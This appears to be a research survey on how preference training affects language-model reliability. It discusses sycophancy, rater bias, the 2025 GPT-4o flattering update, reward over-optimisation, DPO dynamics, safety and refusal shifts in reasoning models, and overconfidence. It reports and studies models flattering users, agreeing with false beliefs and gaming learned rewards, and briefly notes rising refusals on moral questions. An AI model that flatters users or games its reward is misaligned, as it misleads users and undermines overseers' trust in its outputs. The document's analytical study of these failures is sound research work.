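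People may share a dislike of being contradicted more than a desire for flattery. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave each of about 400 people one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their instructions. When a simulated user kept pushing back on factual questions, the version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version and 8.7% for the most sycophantic. Participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. But they didn't rate the two sycophantic versions above the ordinary one, which already agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one test.

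The evidence from actual training data is older and weaker. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) analysed 15,000 helpfulness comparisons from Anthropic HH and found that raters tended to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs when other qualities were equal. But the analysis counted explicit and implicit agreement as separate features, which overlapped so much that the estimate for each may be unreliable.

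### How a shared taste makes a model more sycophantic

Shapira and colleagues trace how such a preference changes a model. They consider prompts that contain a false belief. For example, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and adds that the answer is probably yes. Each possible response either agrees with the belief or corrects it.

The path starts with the raters. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer $y_1$ and a correcting answer $y_0$ can teach a reward model to favour agreement, so Shapira and colleagues define the raters' bias as the average log-odds that the agreeing answer wins:

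$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x)}{P(y_0 \succ y_1 \mid x)}\right]$$

The average covers answers the starting model would give. If the agreeing answer wins 62% of the time in every such pair, $B$ is log(62/38), or about 0.49.

This bias then appears in a reward model's scores. The *reward gap* is the average score of agreeing answers minus the average score of correcting ones. If the data are unlimited and Bradley–Terry describes the raters correctly, the gap equals $B$.

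Finally, optimisation acts on the scores. Let $p$ be the share of the starting model's answers that agree with the false belief. With β as the weight of the penalty, training changes that share by

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{Z(x)}\,(m_1 - m_0), \qquad m_a = \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta} \,\big|\, A = a\big]$$

where $A$ is 1 for agreeing answers and 0 for correcting ones. Agreement therefore rises exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. Suppose the starting model agrees 30% of the time and every agreeing answer has a lead of 0.49 points. Training raises agreement to 41% at β = 1 and to 98% at β = 0.1.

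The factor $p(1-p)$ is close to zero when the starting model almost never agrees with the false belief, so such a model is much harder to make sycophantic. If it agrees once in 10,000 answers, the same training at β = 0.1 raises the rate only to 1.3%.

With very weak optimisation, the sign of the reward gap determines whether agreement rises or falls. Under stronger optimisation, the highest-scoring answers matter more than the average. Suppose 90% of the agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% are so fawning that they lose 99% of the time. The reward gap is then −0.09, and with an extremely heavy penalty (β = 100) agreement falls a little. But at β = 0.1 it rises from 30% to 96%, because the model drops the fawning answers and gives the more tactful agreeing ones instead.

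### A positive gap on a third of prompts

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions from sets such as TriviaQA and TruthfulQA and added a user's mistaken guess or a challenge such as "Are you sure?". For each prompt, they generated 64 answers under an instruction to support the user and 64 under an instruction to be accurate. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons, scored the answers. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts.

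They then tested whether the gap predicts behaviour, using *best-of-N* selection, in which a model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. A larger N plays the same role as a smaller β. As N grew, agreement with the user's error became more common on prompts with a positive gap and less common on prompts with a negative gap. A version of the model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the SFT version it came from.

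By the same figures, the reward models scored the correction higher on 60–70% of prompts. If people universally preferred agreement, the agreeing answers would have scored higher more often. No people compared these answers, so the experiment did not measure $B$, and the link from raters to the reward gap rests on the theorem. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gap may reflect a preference for an encouraging style, because the two sets of answers came from different instructions.

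Some of the variation seems to come from the reward models themselves. *One Bias After Another* (2026) took questions where a reward model had ranked the right answer first, and measured how often it switched to a wrong answer when the user suggested one. On school maths questions, a reward model with 0.6 billion weights switched 59.6% of the time, while one with 8 billion from the same series switched 25.2%. A reward model that can't do the maths may have little to rely on besides the user's hint. Shapira and colleagues found no such advantage for larger reward models, though the ones they tested were older and came from different families.

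### Subtracting the reward for agreement

The correction that Shapira and colleagues propose leaves the raters alone and changes the score. It subtracts a penalty λ from every answer that agrees with a false belief:

$$r_{\mathrm{corr}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,A(x,y), \qquad \lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \beta \log \frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

In the example where every agreeing answer leads by 0.49 points, λ is 0.49. The penalty cancels the lead, and the trained model agrees 30% of the time, the same as before training. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all models no more sycophantic than the starting model, this one is closest to the model ordinary RLHF would have produced. The penalty is meant to stop training from adding sycophancy, so any sycophancy in the starting model remains.

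They did not train a model with the penalty, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy in best-of-N selection by subtracting a cruder agreement signal. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) also reports that a penalty on sycophancy made a model less sensitive to users' stated opinions. Nobody has shown that the exact penalty preserves more of the benefits of preference training than a cruder one. The exact penalty also requires a reliable detector of agreement with false beliefs, and a model under strong optimisation may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

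Suppressing one shared bias can also strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B with a penalty on length. Its answers became shorter, but it also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions, neither of which happened without the penalty. They reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found none that reported enough evidence to rule out this kind of swap.

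### Features that reward models like and people don't

So far the argument has assumed that a reward model reproduces its raters' taste accurately. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested this for five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They built *counterfactual pairs*, in which two answers differ mainly in one feature. A language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites with each other, rather than with the original, to keep the side effects of rewriting out of the result. The sycophantic version of an answer about exercise, for instance, described the user as "absolutely right to ask" and the question as insightful.

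For each feature, three people judged 100 pairs of answers, with the majority deciding, and four reward models scored the same answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues correlated the difference in the feature between the two answers with which answer was chosen. A correlation near +1 would mean the answer with more of the feature nearly always won, and zero would mean the feature made no difference. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was −0.12 for people's choices and +0.36 for the reward models' choices.

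These numbers weaken the shared-bias view. If people mildly dislike these features in isolation, their shared taste can't fully explain why a reward model favors them. The training data suggests another explanation. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training set, when only one of the two answers contained jargon, that answer was chosen 54.4% of the time. Jargon in ordinary answers may accompany expertise, which raters have good reason to value. People liked jargon less in the counterfactual pairs, which add it without the expertise. A reward model trained on the ordinary pairs can easily learn to favor jargon instead of expertise.

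Part of the exaggeration also comes from the counting method. When only one answer in a training pair used a list, it was the chosen one 65.5% of the time, whereas the reward models scored the structured answer higher in 89.5% of the counterfactual pairs. A reward model that had learned to give lists a small, constant bonus would score the list higher every time. But this can't turn an average dislike into an average liking, so the difference in sign still needs an explanation.

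Sycophancy is an exception to the average result. Reward models chose the flattering answer about as often as people did, or slightly less, and people chose it only about half the time, so the raters showed no shared bias toward it. However, the flattery in these pairs was blatant, and the raters were reading replies to opinions that were not their own. Reward models overvalued vagueness and jargon the most, disagreeing with the human majority in more than half of those pairs. For lists, they disagreed in only about 15% of pairs, so their preference for lists reflects one that people share.

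Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the reward models on extra pairs in which the rejected answer had the exaggerated feature. Conflicts with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average, and fell most for vagueness. For sycophancy they rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, because the reward models already favoured flattery less than people did and the extra training widened the gap.

AI judges favored sycophantic answers much more strongly. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose them in about 75–85% of the pairs. A developer who replaces human raters with a single AI judge may therefore get more sycophancy without any diversity of raters, which would fit the change in Tulu 2 after training on GPT-4's choices. *From Constitutions to Control* describes a similar case, in which Google's language model Gemma compared answers using a constitution (a written set of principles) that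 explicitly discourages sycophancy. A reward model fitted to Gemma's choices still gave sycophancy a positive weight.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw a sycophantic update to GPT-4o from ChatGPT. It began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

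OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) treats user feedback as a prominent but partial cause of sycophancy in a ChatGPT update. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. The company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it sometimes favours more agreeable answers.

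The checks before release had the same weakness as the training signal. In a trial, a small share of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks had no test for sycophancy, and the company went with the users' verdict. It later called this the wrong decision.

This account fits the shared-bias view well, since people with all sorts of opinions pressed the thumbs-up button and tended to favour agreeable answers. It also supports explanations based on the training method, because users presumably had this preference before the update, and it did less damage while another reward outweighed it. Careless clicking is a poor explanation, since random errors wouldn't favour flattery. A better one is that users gave a thumbs-up they would take back on reflection. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*,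 attributes the episode to too much focus on short-term feedback.

Conflict between users is the least fitting explanation, although the same statement mentions it. OpenAI writes that a single default can't capture every preference when 500 million people use ChatGPT each week. That explains why any default will annoy somebody, but not why this one moved towards flattery. The evidence is limited, since OpenAI calls its analysis an early assessment and reports no results for the update without the new feedback signal.

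### What adding raters should do

The two views lead to different predictions about what happens when the pool of raters changes. If conflict is the cause, a more uniform pool should make the model more reliable, and adding people who disagree with the existing raters should make it less reliable. If a shared bias is the cause, a more uniform pool should not help. Adding people should help if they have different biases, even though this increases disagreement, and should have no effect if they have the same bias.

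Suppose 70 of 100 raters choose an answer that agrees with the user over one that corrects them, which gives the agreeing answer a lead of 0.85 points. Adding 100 raters from a different country does not change that lead if 70 of them also choose the agreeing answer, even if their politics and sense of humour are very different. If only 30 of the new raters choose it, the combined pool splits evenly and the lead disappears.

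Adding fewer newcomers might look useless even if the shared-bias view is right. With 50 of this second kind, the lead falls to 0.27 points, but a model starting from even odds and trained at β = 0.1 would still agree 94% of the time, down from more than 99.9%. An experiment that tested only the finished model could easily miss this improvement, so it would also have to measure the reward gap.

Which new raters would add a relevant difference to the pool depends on why raters reward agreement with the user. Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons. Raters may find agreement kinder or more supportive, even when they don't share the user's belief. In that case, balancing the pool between left and right, for example, will not help. Alternatively, raters may favour answers that match their own beliefs. If so, users who rate replies to their own questions will always reward agreement, but independent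 raters' choices will cancel out if half of them hold the user's belief and half don't.

Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture, though they didn't test it, that training on ratings by the people who wrote the prompts produces more sycophantic models than training on ratings by others. ChatGPT's thumbs-up button collects ratings from the people who wrote the prompts. There also seems to be no direct test of whether adding raters with different biases reduces sycophancy.

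Existing studies provide only limited and mixed evidence. As the conjecture would predict, raters in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* showed no clear preference for flattery when they judged replies to other people's opinions. But participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues preferred sycophantic responses even when the quarrel wasn't their own, though the researchers had asked them to take the user's side of the story. The effects of sycophancy on participants' judgement barely changed when Cheng and colleagues controlled for demographics, personality and attitudes to AI. If the preference for sycophancy is equally widespread, recruiting raters who differ in these ways would add few with a different bias.

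Working conditions could also create a shared bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that long exposure to distressing material might shift what raters reward, for instance towards more emotional answers. They present this as a hypothesis and have no data yet. Adding raters would not remove a shift common to everyone on the same job. If the hypothesis is right, a developer could recruit raters from every continent and still get a uniform bias because they all work under the same conditions.

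## The case that the training method is the cause

Training could make a model worse even if the labels were flawless and the people who supplied them agreed about everything, because it optimises the model for a score that only approximates what those people want. The explanations so far all attribute the problem to the labels. On this view, reliability depends less on who supplied the labels than on how, and how strongly, the developer optimises the model.

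### When a higher score stops meaning a better answer

A reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons, so it scores some answers wrongly. Suppose it ranks ordinary answers sensibly but gives a huge score to one odd kind of bad answer that never appeared in the comparisons, and the language model writes such an answer once in 1,000 attempts. If the developer generates four answers and keeps the one with the highest score, an odd answer is chosen only 0.4% of the time, and otherwise the selection improves quality. With 1,000 answers, an odd one is chosen 63% of the time. As the number of answers grows, the score keeps rising, but true quality rises at first and then falls. Researchers call this *reward over-optimisation*.

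Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) measured what happens when a model is optimised against a learned reward model. To have a true score for comparison, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its labels for pairs of answers, then optimised against the smaller models. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) summarises their result as a gold score that first rose with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, then declined. The labels always favoured the answer with the higher gold score, so the decline occurred even with a single, consistent rater.

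A 2024 follow-up by some of DPO's inventors found a similar rise and fall in DPO, which has no separate reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, reports that the decline can begin before training completes one pass through the data.

How much optimisation can a given amount of data support? Aouad and colleagues derived a limit:

$$\text{gain} \;\le\; s\,\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

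The gain is the rise in true score over the starting model, and $s$ is the spread of true scores among answers. $K$ is the permitted divergence from the starting model, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to any one prompt. While $K$ is small, more optimisation raises the limit on the gain. Once $K$ passes the logarithm, only more data can raise that limit, and further optimisation mainly increases the chance that the reward model's errors determine which answer is chosen.

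Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion weights and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable true score grew in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, so adding data helps slowly. To double √(log M), a developer with 600 comparisons would need about 130 billion. The pattern also held, though slightly less closely, when they drew the labels at random according to the Bradley–Terry model, which changed 33.6% of them. The true score was a single number from another reward model, so these experiments can't show whether truthfulness in particular falls.

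An imperfect reward model doesn't always cause a decline. If it overrates every answer by ten points, it still ranks them perfectly, so choosing the highest-scoring answer from any number does no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses this kind of example to argue that errors matter only if they favour the answers that optimisation will select. It also cites an analysis in which true quality could rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. This makes the labels part of the explanation too, since a liking for padding shared by all raters would lead the reward model to overrate padded answers, which optimisation would then select.

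### One steady judge or many unsteady ones

If conflict between raters causes the damage, a single AI judge should be safer than a crowd. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) trained LLaMA 7B on labels from crowdworkers, from GPT-4 with one prompt, and from a simulated crowd. They built the simulated crowd of 13 AI annotators from three models with various prompts, and flipped 25% of its labels at random. As optimisation continued, win rates rose and then fell with the human labels and the simulated crowd, but didn't fall with the single-prompt GPT-4 labels.

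That looks like support for the diversity hypothesis until one separates the crowd's two ingredients. Dubois and colleagues did so by training reward models on four kinds of labels and using them for best-of-N selection:

| Source of labels | Labels flipped | Win rate as N grows |
|---|---|---|
| One GPT-4 annotator | None | Keeps rising |
| 13 different annotators | None | Keeps rising |
| One GPT-4 annotator | 25% | Seems to rise, then fall |
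| 13 different annotators | 25% | Rises, then falls most clearly |

Random error in the labels accounted for most of the effect. Diversity among the annotators did no visible harm by itself, but it seemed to worsen the effect when the labels were noisy. Gao and colleagues saw a decline even without noise, so noise isn't necessary, but it probably makes the decline happen sooner.

The 13 annotators are a weak substitute for people with different values. Two had instructions to prefer long or short answers, but most of the variation came from which model each annotator used. Dubois and colleagues also measured only win rates.

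GPT-4 was the more consistent judge, but its labels did not produce the better assistant. When people compared the trained models with an older OpenAI model, the PPO model trained on human labels won 55% of the time and the one trained on GPT-4's labels won 50%. The starting model won 44%, and the one trained on the noisy simulated crowd won 43%. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) reports a tie in its head-to-head comparison of human and AI labels. An AI judge can also share people's biases. In *AlpacaFarm*, people chose the longer answer 62% of the time and the simulated annotators 64%, so replacing human labels with simulated ones would hardly change the pressure towards longer answers.

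### How DPO can make the chosen answer less likely

DPO trains a model to widen the gap between the chosen and rejected answers. The gap also widens if both become less likely and the rejected answer falls faster, a side effect known as *likelihood displacement*. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics Beyond Likelihood Displacement*, trace it to the way one update affects both answers. Let $z_w$ and $z_l$ be the logarithms of the model's probabilities for the chosen and rejected answers. During training they change at the rates

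$$\dot z_w = d_w\|g_w\|^2 - d_l\langle g_w, g_l\rangle, \qquad \dot z_l = d_w\langle g_w, g_l\rangle - d_l\|g_l\|^2$$

The gradient $g_w$ is the direction in the model's weights that raises $z_w$ fastest, and $g_l$ is the same for $z_l$. $d_w$ and $d_l$ measure how hard the loss pushes the chosen answer up and the rejected one down. The inner product $\langle g_w, g_l\rangle$ is large when the two gradients point the same way. They usually do, because both answers respond to the same prompt and often share much of their wording. Pushing the rejected answer down then also pushes the chosen one down.

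DPO pushes the chosen answer up and the rejected answer down with equal strength. Suppose that strength is 1, the gradients of the chosen and rejected answers' log-probabilities have lengths 1 and 1.5, and their cosine similarity is 0.8. Their dot product is then 1.2. The chosen answer's log-probability changes at a rate of 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, and the rejected answer's at 1.2 − 2.25 = −1.05. Both answers become less likely, but the gap between them grows, so the loss falls as intended.

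The lost probability has to go to answers that appear in neither half of the pair, and nothing in the loss makes those answers accurate. Unanimous raters would not prevent this, because the cause is the similarity of the gradients and the equal pushes. Chen and colleagues derive the range of $d_w/d_l$ in which the chosen answer doesn't fall and the rejected one doesn't rise:

$$\rho\,\frac{\|g_l\|}{\|g_w\|} \;\le\; \frac{d_w}{d_l} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\rho}\,\frac{\|g_l\|}{\|g_w\|}$$

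where ρ is the cosine similarity. In the example, the ratio must lie between 1.2 and about 1.9, and DPO's ratio of 1 is too low. When Chen and colleagues rescaled the two pushes to bring training into this range, results on later benchmarks often improved.

### When DPO and RLHF stop being equivalent

DPO's appeal rests on its reaching the same solution as RLHF. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that this holds only if the starting model isn't too strongly attached to the rejected answer. Their condition is

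$$\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)} \;>\; -\,\frac{r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

If 60% of raters prefer the chosen answer and β = 0.1, the best RLHF model favours that answer only if the starting model's odds for the rejected answer are below about 58:1. If those odds are 99:1, as in the earlier example, the best RLHF model still gives the rejected answer 63% of the time. Yang and colleagues argue that DPO only rewards improvement over the starting model. If training lowers the odds for the rejected answer from 99:1 to 2:1, the loss falls, even though the model is still more likely to give that answer.

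The algebra that links DPO to RLHF works on both sides of the threshold, so with unlimited labels that split 60–40, both methods would produce the same 63%. Real datasets usually have only one label per pair, and the methods can then give different results. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which DPO's implied scores grew towards infinity, until even the preferred answers had almost no probability.

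They also argue that DPO gets stuck because its updates weaken as the model approaches even odds. In the example, the weight on each update drops from 0.50 to 0.39 at β = 0.1, which is hardly enough for DPO to get stuck. At β = 1, it drops to 0.01.

The condition also means that disagreement among raters makes the starting model's habits, including bad ones, harder to train away. At β = 0.1, a 90% majority could overturn odds of 3.5 billion to 1 in the starting model, a 60% majority 58 to 1, and a 51% majority only 1.5 to 1.

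### Rewards that involve no raters

Some models learn from rewards that don't depend on human preferences. For example, developers train reasoning models by rewarding correct solutions to mathematics or programming problems, which a program can check. If these models also become less reliable, conflict between raters can't be the only cause.

*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* compared ordinary instruct models with reasoning models that developers had made in three ways: SFT on worked solutions, distillation (training a model on a stronger model's output), and reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning models were trained with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which has a model write a group of answers to one problem and favours those that score above the group's average.

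One test measured agreement with stereotypes on about 3,460 prompts, with an AI judge labelling the answers. In its "untargeted" version, the model first receives an instruction that it need not follow any content policy and that rude language is welcome, without any group being named. The reinforcement-learning models gave stereotyped answers 11.15% of the time, against 1.82% for the instruct models. They did worse on most other tests too:

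| Test | Instruct models | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped answers, neutral instructions | 4.91% | 14.40% |
| Toxicity despite instructions to avoid it | 13.46% | 20.89% |
| Correct verdicts on short moral questions | 59.14% | 53.31% |
| Refusals to give such a verdict | 0.52% | 15.77% |
| Declining to answer about events after training | 24.52% | 16.66% |

The averages hide a great deal. Only three models make up the 11.15%, and the 1.82% comes from the baselines for all three kinds of training, with some counted more than once. The three models' own baselines average 2.00%, so that matters little. It matters more that one small model accounts for most of the rise, and that two of the three had gone through distillation first. Their developers started from DeepSeek's distilled models, which the study tested as well:

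| Model after reinforcement learning | Instruct baseline | Distilled model it started from | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, 1.5B | 6.00% | 25.00% | 22.83% |
| DeepCoder, 14B | 0.00% | 4.00% | 5.63% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 0.00% | Not applicable | 5.00% |

DeepScaleR's stereotyping rate was already high before the reinforcement learning and then fell slightly. With neutral instructions, its rate of 43.04% accounts for the whole increase in the average, since the other two models stay below 0.2%. The toxicity result is harder to attribute to other causes. With neutral instructions, Qwen3-4B-Thinking scored 35.66% on toxicity, against 8.55% for the instruct version, but these are separate releases and may differ in more than the reward.

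The regressions are also hard to interpret because an instruct model has usually gone through preference training, so the reasoning stage may be weakening good behaviour that human preferences had put there. The study offers an explanation of this kind. It measured how far each 1.5B model had drifted from its instruct baseline and found the largest drift after SFT, which also produced the highest average toxicity, 41.93% with neutral instructions. The study describes this analysis as diagnostic rather than causal. If this explanation is right, the regressions show that later training can undo preference training, which is a separate problem from conflicting raters.

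A cleaner comparison starts from raw models with no preference training to lose. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Red Teaming Large Reasoning Models*, included three such pairs, in which reinforcement learning was the only later training:

| Model after reinforcement learning | Truthfulness, before and after | Successful attacks, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 26.37% → 25.70% | 70.05% → 73.86% |
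| DeepMath-Zero | 27.52% → 26.42% | 70.00% → 72.25% |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 22.82% → 36.18% | 56.18% → 64.42% |

Safety got worse in all three, while truthfulness barely changed in two and rose sharply in the third. But many of the tests try to mislead a model's reasoning, so a model may score worse on them just because it reasons at length and has more reasoning to attack. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) also directly contradicts *Red Teaming Large Reasoning Models*, concluding that reinforcement learning with checkable rewards can improve reasoning without making a model less safe.

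Some of the variation may come from what the reward leaves out. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) found that standard reinforcement learning for reasoning could cut refusals by more than 80%, so that models confidently answered questions with no answer. Rewarding correct solutions does little to encourage refusal when a problem can't be solved. Making 10% of the training problems unanswerable restored much of the appropriate refusal, with little loss of accuracy on answerable problems. More careful raters would not have prevented the harm, because it came from a gap in the training problems.

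### Keeping the labels and changing the training

The most direct test of this view holds the preference data fixed and changes only the training method. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) trained one SFT version of LLaMA-7B in four ways on the same mixture of general and safety data. They used PPO, DPO, ORPO (which combines imitation with comparison) and KTO (which learns from answers marked individually as good or bad).

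On familiar kinds of prompt, the methods were about equally factual. On unfamiliar ones, DPO and KTO did best, and the SFT model's factuality held up worst. PPO and DPO led on safety, where ORPO dropped sharply on unfamiliar prompts. The algorithm evidently affects reliability even when every label stays the same. But if preference optimisation as such damaged factuality, the SFT model should have come out ahead. (The AI judge matched human verdicts on factuality 77.6% of the time, so small differences mean little.)

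The case against the training method is stronger for calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with SFT and with DPO on the same correct answers. DPO also used rejected answers, which were wrong options picked at random or, in two datasets, empty replies. SFT produced well-calibrated confidence, while DPO and reinforcement learning made calibration worse. The correct answers came from the datasets' labels, so the training data contained no conflicting human preferences.

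Experiments that vary β are fewer and harder to interpret. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) varied it for both DPO and PPO on Anthropic HH and found that too large a β could hurt either algorithm, while 0.1 worked well throughout. It measured performance by another reward model's score, which over-optimisation can inflate.

*Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) found that truthfulness fell clearly as β grew in a variant of DPO that corrects for length. This result alone doesn't show whether strong optimisation is the cause, because β has two effects. A larger β keeps DPO's ideal solution closer to the starting model, which suggests weaker optimisation. The paper describes a larger β as more intense training, which can also be right because β multiplies the size of the first updates. In a short run, a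 larger β could therefore take a model further from its starting point. Anyone who wants to test the strength of optimisation has to measure how far the model actually moved.

### How conflict and optimisation could combine

A defender of the diversity hypothesis can accept much of this. A small β turns a narrow majority into near-unanimity, but only if the data contain a narrow majority. Perhaps the raters' disagreement and the training that magnifies it each do little harm alone. But optimisation magnifies a shared bias or a reward model's mistake just as readily, so a decline that grows with optimisation doesn't show what the optimisation is magnifying.

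An experiment could find out by varying both factors at once. These invented figures give the number of false answers per 100 questions:

| Labels | Weak optimisation | Strong optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Raters agree | 10 | 12 |
| Raters disagree | 11 | 25 |

Here disagreement adds one false answer under weak optimisation and 13 under strong, which indicates an interaction between conflict and the training method. If either alone were at fault, disagreement would add the same number in both columns. The experiment would need to define "weak" and "strong" by distance from the SFT model, not by β. It would also need a third row, in which raters agree but random flips produce equally divided votes. If that row also reached 25, noise would explain the result as well as conflict does.

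Existing studies have found similar interactions, but mostly with noise or with the quality of the pairs. The flipped labels in *AlpacaFarm* did harm only when the developer selected from many answers. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), where 25% of the labels were wrong, optimising against a single reward model eventually made the language model worse. Combining several reward models kept performance close to its best, even over a much longer run of PPO. *β-DPO* (2024) found that the best β depends on the data and is smaller when the two answers in each pair are close in quality. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, more than 92% of PPO's answers were safe whichever selection of preference pairs the researchers used, while DPO's results depended more on the selection.

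The closest thing to a test with conflicting raters is a comparison in *AlpacaFarm*, where over-optimisation was strongest when the feedback came from 13 annotators and included noise. This supports the defence only weakly, because noise accounted for most of the effect and all 13 annotators were prompted versions of three OpenAI models.

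## Why preference-trained models become overconfident

Calibration is a useful test case for the hypothesis because researchers have proposed several causes for its decline and developed a fix for each. If conflict between raters were the main cause, overconfidence should be rare where there is no such conflict.

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, credit OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 with first observing the problem in preference-trained models, and they call it universal among them. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that models trained only to predict text are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but that instruction tuning and RLHF worsen their calibration, even when accuracy improves.

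Researchers measure confidence in two ways. They can read off the probability the model gives its answer, such as the letter B, or ask the model to write down how sure it is. The two measures can differ, and a method that corrects one may not help the other.

### Calibration before and after

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, asked models to write a confidence from 0 to 10 after each answer. They compared SFT models with PPO and DPO versions on six sets of questions, with and without step-by-step reasoning. Parikh, Panchal and colleagues (2026), in *CATTO*, used the probability of the answer instead, and tested Qwen3 4B on five datasets before and after DPO. Averaging their results gives these expected calibration errors, in percentage points:

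| Model and training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, PPO (Leng and colleagues) | 38.7 | 35.5 |
| Mistral 7B, PPO (Leng and colleagues) | 36.9 | 36.9 |
| Mistral 7B, DPO (Leng and colleagues) | 36.9 | 36.2 |
| Qwen3 4B, DPO, tested on the dataset it trained on (Parikh and colleagues) | 25.1 | 25.0 |
| Qwen3 4B, DPO, trained on MMLU and tested on other datasets (Parikh and colleagues) | 25.8 | 27.9 |

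The average error rises only in the last row, although both papers present preference training as harmful to calibration. For Llama 3 8B, the error fell in 9 of the 12 tests. The SFT models were badly calibrated before they were trained on any comparisons, so preference training can't account for most of the error.

Calibration error seldom rose, partly because it depends on accuracy as well as confidence. PPO raised Llama 3 8B's average accuracy from 54.9% to 59.2%. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error, or about 94% before PPO and 95% after. Confidence therefore rose less than accuracy, which reduced the calibration error.

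The damage is easier to see on unfamiliar questions. Training Qwen3 on MMLU with DPO raised its accuracy on ANLI, a test of whether one statement follows from another, from 30.8% to 37.1%. But its calibration error also rose, from 17.4 to 23.3 points, so its confidence must have grown faster than its accuracy.

An average can also hide the most worrying mistakes, which are the ones a model makes with high confidence. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) followed Mistral and Llama models through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. The models' probabilities became more concentrated at every stage, and the later stages multiplied the number of confident errors by up to 13.7.

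### Collapse onto one option

When raters only modestly prefer one answer to another, preference training can make a model nearly certain of it. Xiao and colleagues argue that this preference collapse spreads to factual questions. A model that has learned to put nearly all its probability on one of two answers also puts nearly all of it on one of options A to D in an exam, whether or not that option is correct.

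They tested four models, chosen partly for their notably poor calibration. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B was decently calibrated, so they used a version from the Tulu 3 project instead. They also list Vicuna 7B as an RLHF model, although their appendix describes only fine-tuning on about 125,000 conversations users had shared. If that description is complete, Vicuna reached a calibration error of 14.2% without training on any preference pairs.

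Their fix, *calibration-aware fine-tuning*, trains the finished model to give the correct letter on 3,000 multiple-choice questions. They compared it with temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a single number to make its probabilities less extreme. This never changes which option the model ranks highest, so accuracy stays the same.

| Model | Error before | Error after temperature scaling | Error after fine-tuning | Accuracy before and after fine-tuning |
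|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 19.5% | 11.3% | 2.4% | 62.3% → 64.1% |
| Vicuna 7B | 14.2% | 6.0% | 3.8% | 43.4% → 44.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 15.6% | 6.7% | 5.4% | 62.1% → 66.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 20.1% | 8.0% | 6.5% | 63.3% → 65.1% |

The repair is ordinary SFT on the correct letters. It works well, but it would probably work on overconfidence from any source. If option A is right for 70% of the questions that the model cannot tell apart, the average loss on them is lowest when the model assigns A a probability of 70%. Training on enough such questions therefore improves calibration.

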